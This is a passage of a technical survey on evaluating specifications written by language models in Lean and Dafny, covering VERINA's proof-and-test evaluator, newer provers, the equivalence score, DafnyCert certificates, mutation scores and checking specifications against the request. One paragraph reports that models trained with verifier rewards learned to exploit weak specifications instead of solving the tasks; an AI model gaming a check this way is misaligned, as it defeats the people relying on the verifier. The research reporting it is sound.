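Both postcondition formulas use the reference precondition P rather than the generated precondition P′. A mistake in P′ therefore does not affect the grade for the generated postcondition Q′, and a developer can see which half of the specification needs repair.

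### From proof attempt to verdict

Let R stand for any one of the four claims. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. **Prove.** A language model tries to write a Lean proof of R for all inputs and outputs. If Lean accepts the proof, R holds.
2. **Substitute.** If there is no proof, the evaluator replaces *x* and *y* with the values from a test, which leaves a statement about a single case.
3. **Calculate.** Lean's `decide` command evaluates this statement if Lean has a decision procedure for it.
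4. **Sample.** If it has none, the `plausible` command generates 1,000 sets of values for the variables that remain, in search of a counterexample.
5. **Repeat with the negation.** The evaluator does the same for "not R". If one of the two runs gives a definite result and the other does not, it uses the definite one.

The last step matters because sampling can't settle every claim directly. For the integer square root postcondition with *n* = 10 and the wrong output 2, the evaluator must show that the postcondition rejects 2, meaning that a larger answer exists. `plausible` cannot establish this, but if it tests the opposite claim, that the postcondition accepts 2, it will probably find the counterexample 3, which shows that the postcondition rejects 2.

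There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Grounds | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| R holds | Lean accepted a proof | Pass |
| R might hold | No proof, but R passed the tests | Pass |
| R does not hold | A counterexample | Fail |
| Unknown | Neither proof nor testing gave a result | Fail in the lower bound, pass in the upper bound |

A counterexample is as conclusive as a proof, because R is a claim about all cases and one failure refutes it. A "might hold" result is weaker because it covers only the cases in the test suite, but it counts the same as a proof in the score.

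### Two wrong preconditions for removeElement

The task of removing the element at position *k* from an array *s* shows how the steps fit together. The reference precondition is k < s.size, where s.size is the length of the array. Suppose a model writes k < s.size − 1 instead. Soundness would require

k < s.size ⇒ k < s.size − 1

for every array and position. This is false, so no prover can prove it, and the evaluator moves on to the tests. One positive test has *s* = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and *k* = 4. Substituting these values gives

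4 < 5 ⇒ 4 < 4,

a true statement implying a false one. `decide` can work this out immediately, and the verdict is that the precondition is unsound.

Now suppose the model writes k < s.size + 1. Completeness would require this to imply k < s.size. A negative test uses the same array with *k* = 5, which gives

5 < 6 ⇒ 5 < 5.

This is false as well, so the precondition is incomplete.

Each candidate is wrong in only one direction. Any position below s.size − 1 is also below s.size, so the stricter candidate is complete, and the laxer one is sound for a similar reason. Both proofs need only simple arithmetic, so a prover should be able to complete them. The evaluator can therefore return a proof in one direction and a counterexample in the other for the same precondition.

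With *k* = 2, both candidates give the same answer as the reference, so a test suite containing only that position would have accepted them. A prover doesn't depend on well-chosen tests because it can use any values. For example, it could refute the stricter precondition with a one-element array and *k* = 0.

A postcondition can be both incomplete and unsound. One task is to return the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number, or 0 if the number is 0 or has no such factor. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition that allows the result 0 only when none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides the input. All four divide 0, so for the input 0 this postcondition rejects the correct output 0 and accepts the wrong output 2. VERINA's test suite contains both cases, so the tests refute both completeness and soundness.

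### How much each stage settled in 2025

Ye and colleagues measured how often each stage confirmed that a whole specification was sound and complete. They used the same two models to write the specifications and to act as provers.

| How the specification was confirmed | Specifications by o4-mini | Specifications by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by testing | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Proved, with o4-mini as the prover | 3.7% | 3.7% |
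| Proved, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the prover | 1.6% | 2.6% |

A rate of 3.7% is seven specifications out of 189. The better prover confirmed roughly one of o4-mini's specifications for every 14 that testing accepted.

They also varied the number of values that `plausible` generates, to see whether 1,000 is enough. The results below are for o4-mini's specifications, averaged over five random seeds.

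| Values generated | Proved | Might hold (direct tests) | Might hold (sampling) | Refuted | Unknown | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 10.5% | 24.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.6% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% | 24.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.7% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% | 24.1% |

With 1,000 values, the three columns for accepted specifications add up to 48.1%, compared with 51.0% in the previous table. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with proofs. More specifications failed to compile than were refuted, so the most common problem was invalid Lean rather than a wrong meaning.

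Increasing the number of values from 10 to 100 settled about three more specifications in every hundred, and increasing it further changed almost nothing. Ye and colleagues conclude that 1,000 values are sufficient. That is right for the variables these values fill in, which are the ones left over once a test has fixed the input and output. But the experiment did not vary the number of tests, and generating more values will not expose a specification that is wrong only on an input outside the test suite.

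### Postconditions that testing cannot settle

For some specifications, both `decide` and `plausible` are inconclusive. One example is a model-written postcondition for the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the most elements one can pick, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. For [3, 1, 2] the answer is 2, from picking 1 and 2. The postcondition contains a condition on every list of integers, and there are infinitely many, so `decide` can't check it by computation. Sampling with `plausible` doesn't help much either, because a random list is rarely a subsequence of the one in the test. The evaluator therefore returns "unknown".

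The same requirement can be written in a form that Lean can calculate, which makes it testable. *Aristotle Learns to Code*, a post from Harmonic, which builds a Lean prover, quotes one of VERINA's postconditions for this problem. This postcondition constructs all the subsequences of the input, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the result to be the largest of their lengths. A list of three elements has only eight subsequences, so Lean can check them quickly.

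"Unknown" verdicts were more common on harder tasks. VERINA has 108 tasks translated from Dafny and 81 harder ones adapted from students' work. When the evaluator checked whether o4-mini's postconditions were complete, 12.5% of the verdicts were unknown on the easier tasks and 27.7% on the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.0 had 29.9% on the harder tasks. Ye and colleagues observe that more capable models often write postconditions with more complicated logic, which leads to more unknown verdicts. A method that relies on testing could therefore settle a smaller share of specifications as the models writing them improve.

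The 7.2% in the table above may understate the problem. In the detailed results for o4-mini, the refutation rates for the four claims add up to 17.1%, so at most 17.1% of its specifications can have been refuted, but the table lists 21.3%. Some cases must be classified differently in the two sets of results. In the detailed set, 15.7% of o4-mini's postconditions were unknown for soundness and 19.0% for completeness.

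### How reliable a passed test suite is

Ye and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the tests are reliable. Whenever a proof succeeded, the tests gave the same result. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that the tests had accepted but the provers had not confirmed, and the tests were right every time.

The tests' agreement with successful proofs is weaker evidence than it seems. A claim that is true for all inputs and outputs is also true for those in the suite, so correctly labelled tests cannot contradict a valid proof. Agreement checks the labels and the evaluator's code, but it does not show whether the tests accept wrong specifications, because a specification with a proof isn't wrong.

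The 20 inspected cases do bear on that question, but 20 is a small number. If a share *e* of such acceptances were mistaken, a random sample of 20 would contain no mistakes with probability (1 − e)^20. This probability is 5% when *e* is about 14%:

(1 − 0.139)^20 ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, the error rate could be as high as about 14%. For o4-mini, 47.3% of the specifications passed on tests alone. If 14% of those were wrong, the share that is really sound and complete would fall from 51.0% to about 44%. The inspection also depended on people noticing every fault in a logical formula, which is difficult.

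A stronger prover gave a better check on the tests. In December 2025, Harmonic ran its prover, Aristotle, on VERINA's 189 statements, each saying that a reference program meets its reference specification. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, announced that Aristotle had proved 160 statements and disproved 23 by finding counterexamples.

One of the 23 concerns a program that returns the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. In the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], both 4 and 1 occur twice. The postcondition breaks ties in favour of the number that appears first, so the 4 must come before the 1 when *k* = 2. Aristotle proved that the reference program's output for this list does not satisfy the postcondition. Harmonic considers the postcondition wrong because it does not express the intended meaning when numbers are tied.

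All 189 reference programs had passed VERINA's positive tests, and all the reference specifications had given the right answer on the whole suite, so the tests had missed a real conflict between the program and the specification in 23 entries (12%). That figure is not an error rate for generated specifications, because the fault may lie in the program and a conflict may occur only in rare cases. Still, the result shows that suites of this size miss faults fairly often, even when they run every line of the program and people have reviewed each entry.

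### What the method still needs from a reference

All four formulas contain P or Q, so the evaluator can't attempt a proof without a reference specification. Ye and colleagues objected to CLEVER because a developer who has a reference doesn't need another specification. That objection therefore applies equally to the proving stage of their own evaluator.

The testing stage needs only labelled tests, which a user can supply, so a developer with a new request can still use this stage but not the proof stage.

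The loss affects acceptances more than rejections. A correct label still allows a conclusive refutation, so the developer can rule out candidates as firmly as VERINA can. But a surviving specification can never move from "might hold" to "holds". Estimates of how often the tests miss a fault therefore matter more, because no proof of agreement can correct the tests.

A prover can still help such a developer with the "unknown" cases. For the list [3, 1, 2] and the result 2, the claim that no increasing subsequence is longer than 2 is an ordinary mathematical statement that involves only the generated postcondition and the test. Lean may be unable to compute whether it is true, but a prover can show that every subsequence has at most three elements and that the only one with three is not increasing. In this setting, it makes sense to reverse VERINA's order by running the tests first and attempting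 a proof when a test is inconclusive.

### The scores of 2025

OpenAI's o3 did best among the models Ye and colleagues tested, according to their ICLR 2026 abstract. It wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks and correct programs for 72.6%. It proved that a program met its specification in only 4.9% of cases, with one attempt per task.

Postconditions were harder for o3 than preconditions. The evaluator confirmed that its preconditions were sound for 88.7% of tasks and complete for 82.0%, compared with 60.2% and 57.1% for its postconditions. A postcondition has to relate the output to the input, whereas many preconditions are a short check on the input or allow any input.

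These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Sosso and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 tasks in at least one of its runs. Their standard was looser, because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a defensible reading of the task, and the researchers then inspected the results. Even so, the best models no longer seem to have serious trouble writing reasonable specifications for short exercises.

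### Provers since 2025

Proving has improved even more than specification writing. The table shows the share of VERINA's program-correctness statements that different systems have settled.

| Date | System | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3, one attempt | 4.9% | – |
| 2025 | Goedel Prover V2, one attempt | 11.2% | – |
| 2025 | Best result after 64 rounds of corrections | 20.1% | – |
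| December 2025 | Aristotle | 84.7% | 12.2% |
| November 2026 | Eureka | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The system in the last row comes from *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It is a public service built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for the task. It proved 188 of the 189 statements and refuted the other, which lacks a necessary precondition. Lean does not accept proofs of false statements, so at least 22 of the 23 entries that Aristotle had refuted must have changed since.

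Eureka's agent tries out proof steps in Lean, reads the errors and revises. When it submits a proof, a separate program guards against loopholes by rebuilding the original statement, confirming that it is unaltered, rejecting unfinished steps and non-standard axioms, and having Lean check the proof again. The median VERINA proof took 19 minutes, including failed runs, and the average cost was 5.6 cents per task at list prices.

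Much of the progress seems to come from letting models work with Lean's feedback. Ganguly and colleagues report that general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, proved between 10.6% and 19.6% of the VERINA statements when they had 128 attempts at each proof but did not work as agents. The four agent systems in the same comparison each settled at least 84.7%. These systems also use different models and budgets, so feedback may not account for the entire gap.

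*VeriContest* is another collection of short programs, a benchmark of competition problems in Rust. Its creators had found that proof generation was the main obstacle for leading models. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents also proved every theorem in this benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The paper leaves open how well this carries over to commercial code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

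Models still often fail to prove specifications for harder programs. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translated 159 Rust programs into Lean, with a handwritten specification for each. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of the specifications for the smaller programs but only 50.0% for the larger ones, which average 289 lines of Rust. GPT-6 Sol, the second-best model, proved 18.9% overall, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Eureka uses, proved 10.7%.

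The same model scored 99.5% in one study and 10.7% in the other partly because the budgets differed. Li and Wang allowed 100 tool calls per program, while Eureka's agent could take up to 10,000 turns with no time limit. Li and Wang's programs are also longer and their theorems deeper. Interpreting a prover's failures therefore requires first measuring its success rate on specifications like the ones under evaluation, with the same budget.

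Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project, in which Claude proved properties of a different kind, concerning the security of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs written to test the libraries with unusual inputs. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

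This is a much larger scale than VERINA's exercises, but all the libraries have to satisfy the same basic property. Nobody therefore had to describe in logic what each library should compute, or decide whether such a description was right. A library that decompresses files could return the wrong contents and still satisfy the property, unless the test program checks the contents.

### How stronger provers change the balance

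Eureka's 99.5% is for proving that programs meet specifications, so it doesn't transfer directly to VERINA's evaluator, which has to prove that two specifications agree. The closest evidence is from CLEVER, where the three agents that Sosso and colleagues tested proved equivalence on 68 of the 80 tasks with sound references (85%), counting all their runs together. That is far above the 3.7% of 2025, although the tasks differ. Some of the remaining specifications were not equivalent to the reference, so no proof of equivalence was possible.

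With provers this strong, VERINA's first stage could settle most cases that previously needed testing. Ye and colleagues expected this, and their published code already has an option to use `grind`, a newer Lean command that finds many proofs automatically. The uncertain 14% no longer matters for any specification that moves from "might hold" to "holds".

Proofs of the negation are just as valuable, because they can expose faults that no test covers. They also seem affordable. Ganguly and colleagues' ten successful refutations, one on VERINA and nine on another benchmark, cost 26 cents in total and took a median of 14 minutes. An evaluator that attempts proofs of both R and its negation with a strong prover should rarely have to return "unknown" for short programs.

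The tests are still worth running first, because a prover would otherwise spend time on false claims. Ganguly and colleagues tell their agent that the statement is provable and that it should keep going until it succeeds, which would waste a lot of effort if the statement were false. Proving the claims that survive the tests is fairly inexpensive. If the four claims were as hard to prove as program correctness, settling them for all 189 tasks would cost about $42 at Eureka's average rate.

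However, a stronger prover also makes errors in the reference more damaging. For example, VERINA had a faulty reference postcondition for finding the last position of a number in an array. When the search was for 0 in an empty array, it accepted 0 as well as the correct answer, −1. A correct generated postcondition rejects 0, so it is incomplete by VERINA's definition because it doesn't accept everything the reference accepts.

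This would hardly have mattered in 2025, because the prover would have failed, no test in the suite exposed the difference, and the correct postcondition would have passed as "might hold". A strong prover could use the empty array to prove the negation, and the evaluator would then mark the correct postcondition as definitely wrong. The two specifications do disagree, but the error is in the other one. When a refutation relies on an input outside the suite, someone should therefore examine that input and decide which specification is right.

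Stronger provers solve less of the problem for developers without a reference. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells help with these things, but experiments support the point. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed underspecified and exploitable tasks, a further round of training that let the models respond to the verifier's errors raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

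## Checking whether a specification allows only one output

If a request has one correct answer for each input, a specification that accepts two different outputs for the same input is too permissive. A prover can check for this using a program that meets the specification. The check doesn't need a reference specification, so it can help a developer even when the request is new.

### The equivalence score

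Zeng and colleagues, who presented VeriEquivBench at the ICLR 2026 conference, grade a Dafny program and its specification together. The pair earns the *equivalence score* if Dafny can prove two claims:

1. The program meets the specification.
2. For every valid input, any output that the specification allows equals the program's output.

Their example of a failure is a program called Max, which correctly returns the larger of two integers, *a* and *b*. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least *a*. Dafny can prove the first claim. For the second, a script picks an arbitrary integer, assumes that the postcondition allows it, and asserts that Max returns the same integer. In slightly simplified form:

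```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var y: int := *;          // an arbitrary integer
  assume y >= a;            // suppose the postcondition allows it
  var result := Max(a, b);
  assert result == y;       // then Max must return it
}
```

The assertion is false. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the postcondition allows 100, but Max returns 3. If the postcondition also required the result to be at least *b* and equal to one of the two numbers, it would allow only the larger one, and the proof would succeed.

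Dafny checks this script using only Max's postcondition, not its body, so it has to prove that *any* two allowed outputs are equal. By the first claim, the program's own output is allowed, so this is equivalent to the second claim.

If both proofs succeed, then for every valid input *x* and every output *y*,

Q(x, y) ⇔ y = C(x).

The postcondition accepts an output exactly when the program returns it. Running the program on a valid input therefore also tests the postcondition, without having to evaluate a formula with unbounded quantifiers.

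A pass is reliable because Dafny has proved both claims, but a failure may only mean that the verifier was too weak to prove them. This makes older benchmarks' scores hard to interpret. The equivalence score went to only 76% of the entries in Dafny-Synthesis, 61% in CloverBench, and 43% in DafnyBench, a larger collection of Dafny programs.

### Claude's fall from 75.81% to none

Zeng and colleagues also used the score to test Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models. VeriEquivBench has 2,389 problems, of which 2,174 come from LeetCode and 215 are synthetic. The team tested the models only on synthetic problems and, for comparison, on CloverBench.

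Each model had four attempts to write a program and a specification from a request in English. A problem counted as solved if an attempt received the equivalence score and its specification, translated back into plain language, matched the request. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75.81% of CloverBench but none of the synthetic problems. GPT-5 received the equivalence score on 2.65% of the synthetic problems, more than any other model, but often by writing a simplified program that did not meet the request.

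These results don't show that every specification was wrong, because a model had to write the program, the specification and all the proof hints at once. Zeng and colleagues give examples of correct specifications that Dafny could not verify as written. In one, Claude required every number in a list to be a valid position in an array. The proof failed until they rephrased this as an equivalent condition on the number at each place in the list.

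The problems themselves may also be part of the cause. Claude wrote each problem along with a Python solution and tests, and Zeng and colleagues kept the problem if the solution passed at least 85% of the tests. Some of the problems they kept may therefore be ambiguous or have wrong tests.

The result dates from 2025. Models do much better when they only have to supply proof hints. Tan reports that the best model in a re-evaluation of DafnyBench restored the missing hints in about 89% of the benchmark's programs. But that task comes with a finished specification, so the figure doesn't show how a current model would do on VeriEquivBench.

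### Strong and weak specifications

The equivalence score can show that a specification allows only one output, but it can't show that a specification allows several. DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues published in November 2026, can show either.

Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows for the input *x*. Silva and colleagues call a specification

- *strong* if at least one input is valid and A(x) contains exactly one output for every valid *x*, and
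- *weak* if A(x) contains more than one output for some valid *x*.

A strong specification is thus a single-output specification. The output includes any changes the program makes to its inputs, such as sorting an array in place. The definitions of vacuous and infeasible specifications cover the cases where no input is valid or where A(x) is empty.

DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification is strong. If that fails, it searches for evidence that the specification is weak. Either result comes with a *certificate*, a Dafny file that anyone can recheck.

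### Calling the program twice

To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert generates a small program, called a harness, that calls the original program twice on equal inputs. For Max, it would look roughly like this:

```
method CallTwice(a: int, b: int) returns (y1: int, y2: int)
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := Max(a, b);
  y2 := Max(a, b);
}
```

This looks trivial, since running the same program twice on the same input should give the same result. But Dafny again uses only the specification of Max, so what it has to prove is

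P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every input *x* and all outputs y₁ and y₂. With the faulty postcondition, y₁ could be 3 and y₂ could be 100, so the proof fails. A successful proof shows that A(x) contains *at most* one output. Dafny also verifies the original program, which shows that A(x) contains at least one.

The definition also requires that at least one input be valid. To check this, DafnyCert adds "assert false" to the end of the harness. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Dafny may fail to find a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues assume that the precondition can be met. A developer can remove this assumption by finding one input that satisfies the precondition.

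The harness has the same logical content as Zeng and colleagues' script, but it gives Dafny more information to use in the proof. Suppose a program returns a new array containing the squares of the numbers in another array. In the script, the arbitrary array isn't the result of a call. Dafny can't establish that it existed before the program was called, so it loses the facts about the array's contents and the proof fails. The harness avoids this problem because both arrays are results of real calls. On the same collection of programs, DafnyCert proved 515 specifications strong, compared with 453 for the older check.

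Some strong specifications still need proof hints. For example, one program adds neighbouring numbers, so that [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 5]. Its specification determines the length of the result and every number in it, but Dafny doesn't automatically prove that two results satisfying it are the same list. A few extra lines that compare the lists position by position complete the proof.

### Searching for a second program

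To prove that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that also meets it and an input on which the two programs differ. Such a program and input exist in principle for any weak specification that some program meets. If the specification allows another output y′ for the input x₀, the second program can return y′ for x₀ and match the original on every other input.

DafnyCert finds its second programs by mutation, using a tool that Amaral, Mendes and Campos introduced in *MutDafny* (2025). The search has four steps:

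1. Compile the original program to Python, generate up to 200 valid inputs and record the outputs.
2. Create mutants of the original program and have Dafny verify each one against the unchanged specification.
3. Run the mutants that pass on the same inputs.
4. When an output differs from the original's, put the mutant and the input into a certificate and have Dafny check it.

Verification alone is not enough, because a mutant may behave exactly like the original. Running the mutants is not enough either, because a mutant that gives a different output may violate the specification. Suppose Max returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b*, and *b* otherwise. Three possible mutants change its condition:

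| New condition | Meets the faulty specification (result at least *a*) | Meets the correct specification | Differs from Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* > *b* | Yes | Yes | Never |
| *a* ≤ *b* | No | No | Whenever *a* ≠ *b* |
| true | Yes | No | Whenever *a* < *b* |

The third mutant always returns *a*. For the input *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it returns 1 while Max returns 2, which proves that the faulty specification is weak. Under the correct specification, only the first mutant survives, and it returns the same output as Max for every input.

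Feng and colleagues search for a second output instead of a second program, and send any they find back to the language model so it can revise the specification. This is simpler when Lean can evaluate the postcondition on the new output. DafnyCert doesn't need an executable postcondition, because Dafny proves that the mutant satisfies it. But Dafny has to verify the mutant for every valid input, even though a single second output would be enough to show that the specification is weak.

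### The ladder certificate

The ladder program from the first section, which calculates how many rungs to add, shows what a certificate of weakness contains. When a gap is longer than the maximum step, the program adds (gap − 1) / step rungs, rounded down. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the gap from the floor is 463, so the program returns 462. The postcondition requires only a result of zero or more.

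DafnyCert generated a file with three parts:

- the original program and specification, copied unchanged from VeriEquivBench,
- a mutant with the same specification, whose whole body is "result := 0", and
- the input, with one rung at 463 and a maximum step of 1.

`dafny verify` proves that both programs meet the specification. Then `dafny run` checks that the input meets the precondition, which requires at least one rung, positive and increasing heights, and a positive maximum step. It runs both programs on this input, and they return 462 and 0. The specification therefore allows two outputs for the same valid input.

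A separate validator checks the certificate, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it. The validator rebuilds the fixed parts of the file from the benchmark, checks that nobody has altered them, and rejects unproved assumptions. Users still have to trust the validator and Dafny, including Dafny's compiler for certificates of weakness.

Random generation rarely finds a valid input when the precondition requires, for example, a list of positive, increasing numbers. DafnyCert therefore detects common patterns in the precondition and builds inputs that satisfy them. This raised the share of programs for which it found at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

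The mutant comes from a rule that Silva and colleagues added to MutDafny. The rule replaces the whole body of a program with default values. In a sample from VeriEquivBench with 431 weak specifications, this rule alone could expose 69% of them, using less than 1% of the mutants that the full set of rules generates. A program could therefore meet most of the weak specifications without using its input.

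### Results on 3,910 programs

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 programs from Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench and eventually obtained a certificate for every one.

| Specification | Total | Certified automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 587 | 515 (87.7%) |
| Weak | 3,323 | 3,055 (91.9%) |
| All | 3,910 | 3,570 (91.3%) |

A typical proof of strength took 2.6 seconds, and a typical search for weakness took 35 seconds, mostly spent verifying mutants. On a sample of 491 programs, 12 selected mutation rules exposed 402 weak specifications within the time limit, while the full set exposed only 381 because it ran out of time more often.

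DafnyCert left 340 programs uncertified. Silva and colleagues completed four by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which found certificates for all of them for $90 in total. Every certificate passed the same validator, so the labels don't depend on the agent's judgement.

The completed certificates show why the automatic method had failed. In the 72 strong cases, Dafny usually needed an inductive argument, and 59 of the certificates contain a new recursive lemma. In 107 of the 268 weak cases, DafnyCert had found no valid inputs. In another 145, it had found valid inputs, but none on which a surviving mutant differed from the original.

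In this collection, a failed proof of strength almost always meant that the specification was weak. The proof failed for 3,395 programs, and only 72 of their specifications (2%) were strong. But this is largely because 85% of all the specifications in the collection were weak. In Dafny-Synthesis, 77% were strong. If the proof failed for the same share of strong specifications there, about 29% of the specifications without a proof would still be strong. Searching for a second program is therefore most useful when most of the specifications are good.

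### How VeriEquivBench got its labels

Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench already labelled their specifications as strong or weak. The certificates conflict with these labels for 20 of the 218 programs from Dafny-Synthesis (9.2%) and 618 of the 3,692 from VeriEquivBench (16.7%).

VeriEquivBench has one label per file, even when the file contains several programs, so some of its disagreements come from programs that inherited a label meant for the whole file. Files with a single program allow a fairer comparison:

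| VeriEquivBench label | Single-program files | Certificate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 359 | 252 weak (70.2%) |
| Weak | 1,175 | 88 strong (7.5%) |

The labels recorded how a model produced each specification, not how anyone judged it. First, a model translated the request into a specification, which was labeled "strong" whether or not any program met it. Then a model was given this specification, the request and a Python solution, and wrote a verified Dafny program, whose specification was labeled "weak".

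Two of the researchers examined ten of the 88 specifications labeled "weak" but certified strong. All ten matched the request. In four cases, the supposedly stronger version had the same postconditions, and in five it had no postcondition at all.

The 70.2% figure does not measure how often a model writes a weak specification when asked for a strong one. Silva and colleagues could include only verified programs, so they left out 2,612 that Dafny did not verify. Looser specifications are easier to verify, so they are probably overrepresented among the 359.

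In Dafny-Synthesis, people judged each specification against its task. In 19 of the 20 disagreements with these human labels, people had called the specification strong, but it allows more than one output. If the task has only one right answer, the human label was wrong.

### Mutation scores

Before DafnyCert, researchers used mutants to give specifications a score. Amaral and colleagues define the *mutation score* as

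rejected mutants / (rejected mutants + accepted mutants),

where Dafny accepts a mutant if it can verify it against the original specification. They exclude mutants that don't compile and those on which Dafny runs out of time. For the three mutants of Max, the faulty specification scores 1/3 and the correct one scores 2/3.

The correct specification can't score 100%, because one of the mutants is equivalent to the original. To find out how common equivalent mutants are, Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 accepted mutants from 24 files by hand. Of these, 157 were equivalent to their originals and 77 revealed real weaknesses in five specifications. They could not classify the other 50. The inspection took one person eight hours.

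One of the five specifications, for collecting the elements two arrays share, allows the result to leave out shared elements. Lahiri's tests had exposed the same kind of fault for this task. A mutant without the step that adds elements always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it.

Dafny may also reject a mutant that satisfies the postcondition, because the loop invariants written for the original program no longer fit. An average score of 82% across 794 programs therefore doesn't mean that the specifications ruled out 82% of the wrong behaviour.

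FormalBench uses a similar score for Java programs with JML specifications. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) count a mutant as detected whenever the verifier fails to accept it, even if the verifier reaches no verdict, so a specification can score higher just because it is hard to reason about. They filter out equivalent mutants with another tool but acknowledge that some remain. The scores also need to be read alongside the verification rate, because CodeLlama scored 100% with the simplest prompt even though the verifier accepted its specifications for only 0.1% of the 700 programs.

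Silva and colleagues checked mutation scores against certificates. When DafnyCert finds no certificate, it uses the mutation score instead and calls a specification weak if Dafny accepts even one mutant. It did this for 324 programs, 72 of which had strong specifications, and called 61 of those 72 weak because of equivalent mutants. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calling a specification weak only when its mutation score was below 83% would have raised agreement to 0.70, but finding that threshold required the certified labels. The 324 programs were probably harder than average because DafnyCert could not certify them.

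A mutation score can still help a developer compare two drafts of a specification for the same program, and each accepted mutant may point to a fault. But the score doesn't establish whether a specification is strong or weak.

### When several outputs are right

A specification can be weak in DafnyCert's sense and still be what someone wanted. One Dafny-Synthesis program collects the even numbers in an array. Its specification requires the result to contain every even number in the array and no other numbers. For the array [2, 4], it allows [2, 4], [4, 2] and [2, 2, 4]. Zeng and colleagues list this as an ambiguity they could not resolve. The ambiguity is a fault only if order or repetition matters to the person who made the request.

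*Specifying Reusable Components* (2010) defines a postcondition as complete if all the results it allows are equivalent, in whatever sense is appropriate for the program. For example, a postcondition for adding an item to a collection can be complete if only the contents matter, but incomplete if the collection also has an order. If two lists count as the same whenever they contain the same numbers, the specification for even numbers allows only one output. A harness could compare outputs this way instead of checking for strict equality.

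Someone still has to choose the comparison, and sometimes no simple one exists. In the Codeforces problem of dividing numbers into pairs with no common divisor greater than 1, the correct answers have little in common except that they are correct. A comparison that treated them all as the same would have to include the postcondition, because that is the rule for a correct answer.

Changing a specification so that it passes the single-output test can also make it too restrictive. Another program searches an array for its first odd number and returns both whether it found one and its position. The original specification did not constrain the position when the array has no odd number. Zeng and colleagues fixed this "ambiguity" by requiring the position to equal the array's length, because the program happens to return that value. A program that returned −1 instead would now violate the specification,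 although the request may allow it.

DafnyCert does not cover randomised programs, because it assumes that a program always returns the same output for the same input. A randomised program can return different outputs for the same input, so two different outputs would not show that there are two different programs.

### Exact descriptions of the wrong program

The single-output test also doesn't check whether the precondition admits enough inputs. Suppose the specification of Max has the precondition *a* = *b* and the postcondition that the result equals *a*. It allows exactly one output for every valid input, and Max satisfies it, so it is strong. But it excludes every input where the two numbers differ.

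More seriously, a specification can describe a buggy program perfectly. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which compares a specification with a program and can't recover an intention missing from the code. In Dafny-Synthesis, one specification that people had labelled weak was certified strong. It allows only one output, but not the one the task asks for, so the human label was right about the task.

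Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote both the program and the specification for a request to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament bracket. The program returns 2^(n−1) for *n* players, which is the number of possible outcomes of the *n* − 1 matches once the bracket is fixed. The postcondition requires the same number, so the pair earned the equivalence score. The program also passed 85% of the tests that a model had written for the problem, and only a comparison with the request revealed the mistake.

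## Checking a specification against the original request

In the tournament example, the program and its specification matched exactly, but neither answered the question in the request. No proof could have revealed this, because a proof relates formal statements to one another and the request was in English. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. To check a specification against the request, a developer can translate the specification into English, ask a language model whether it matches the request, compare several specifications of the same request, or show the user concrete inputs and outputs.

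### One misreading in the program, specification and tests

Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the user wants [1, 3, 4] but a model assumes [1, 2, 3, 4]. If that model writes the program, the specification and the tests, all three will share the mistake. The program will verify, the specification can allow exactly one output, and every test will pass.

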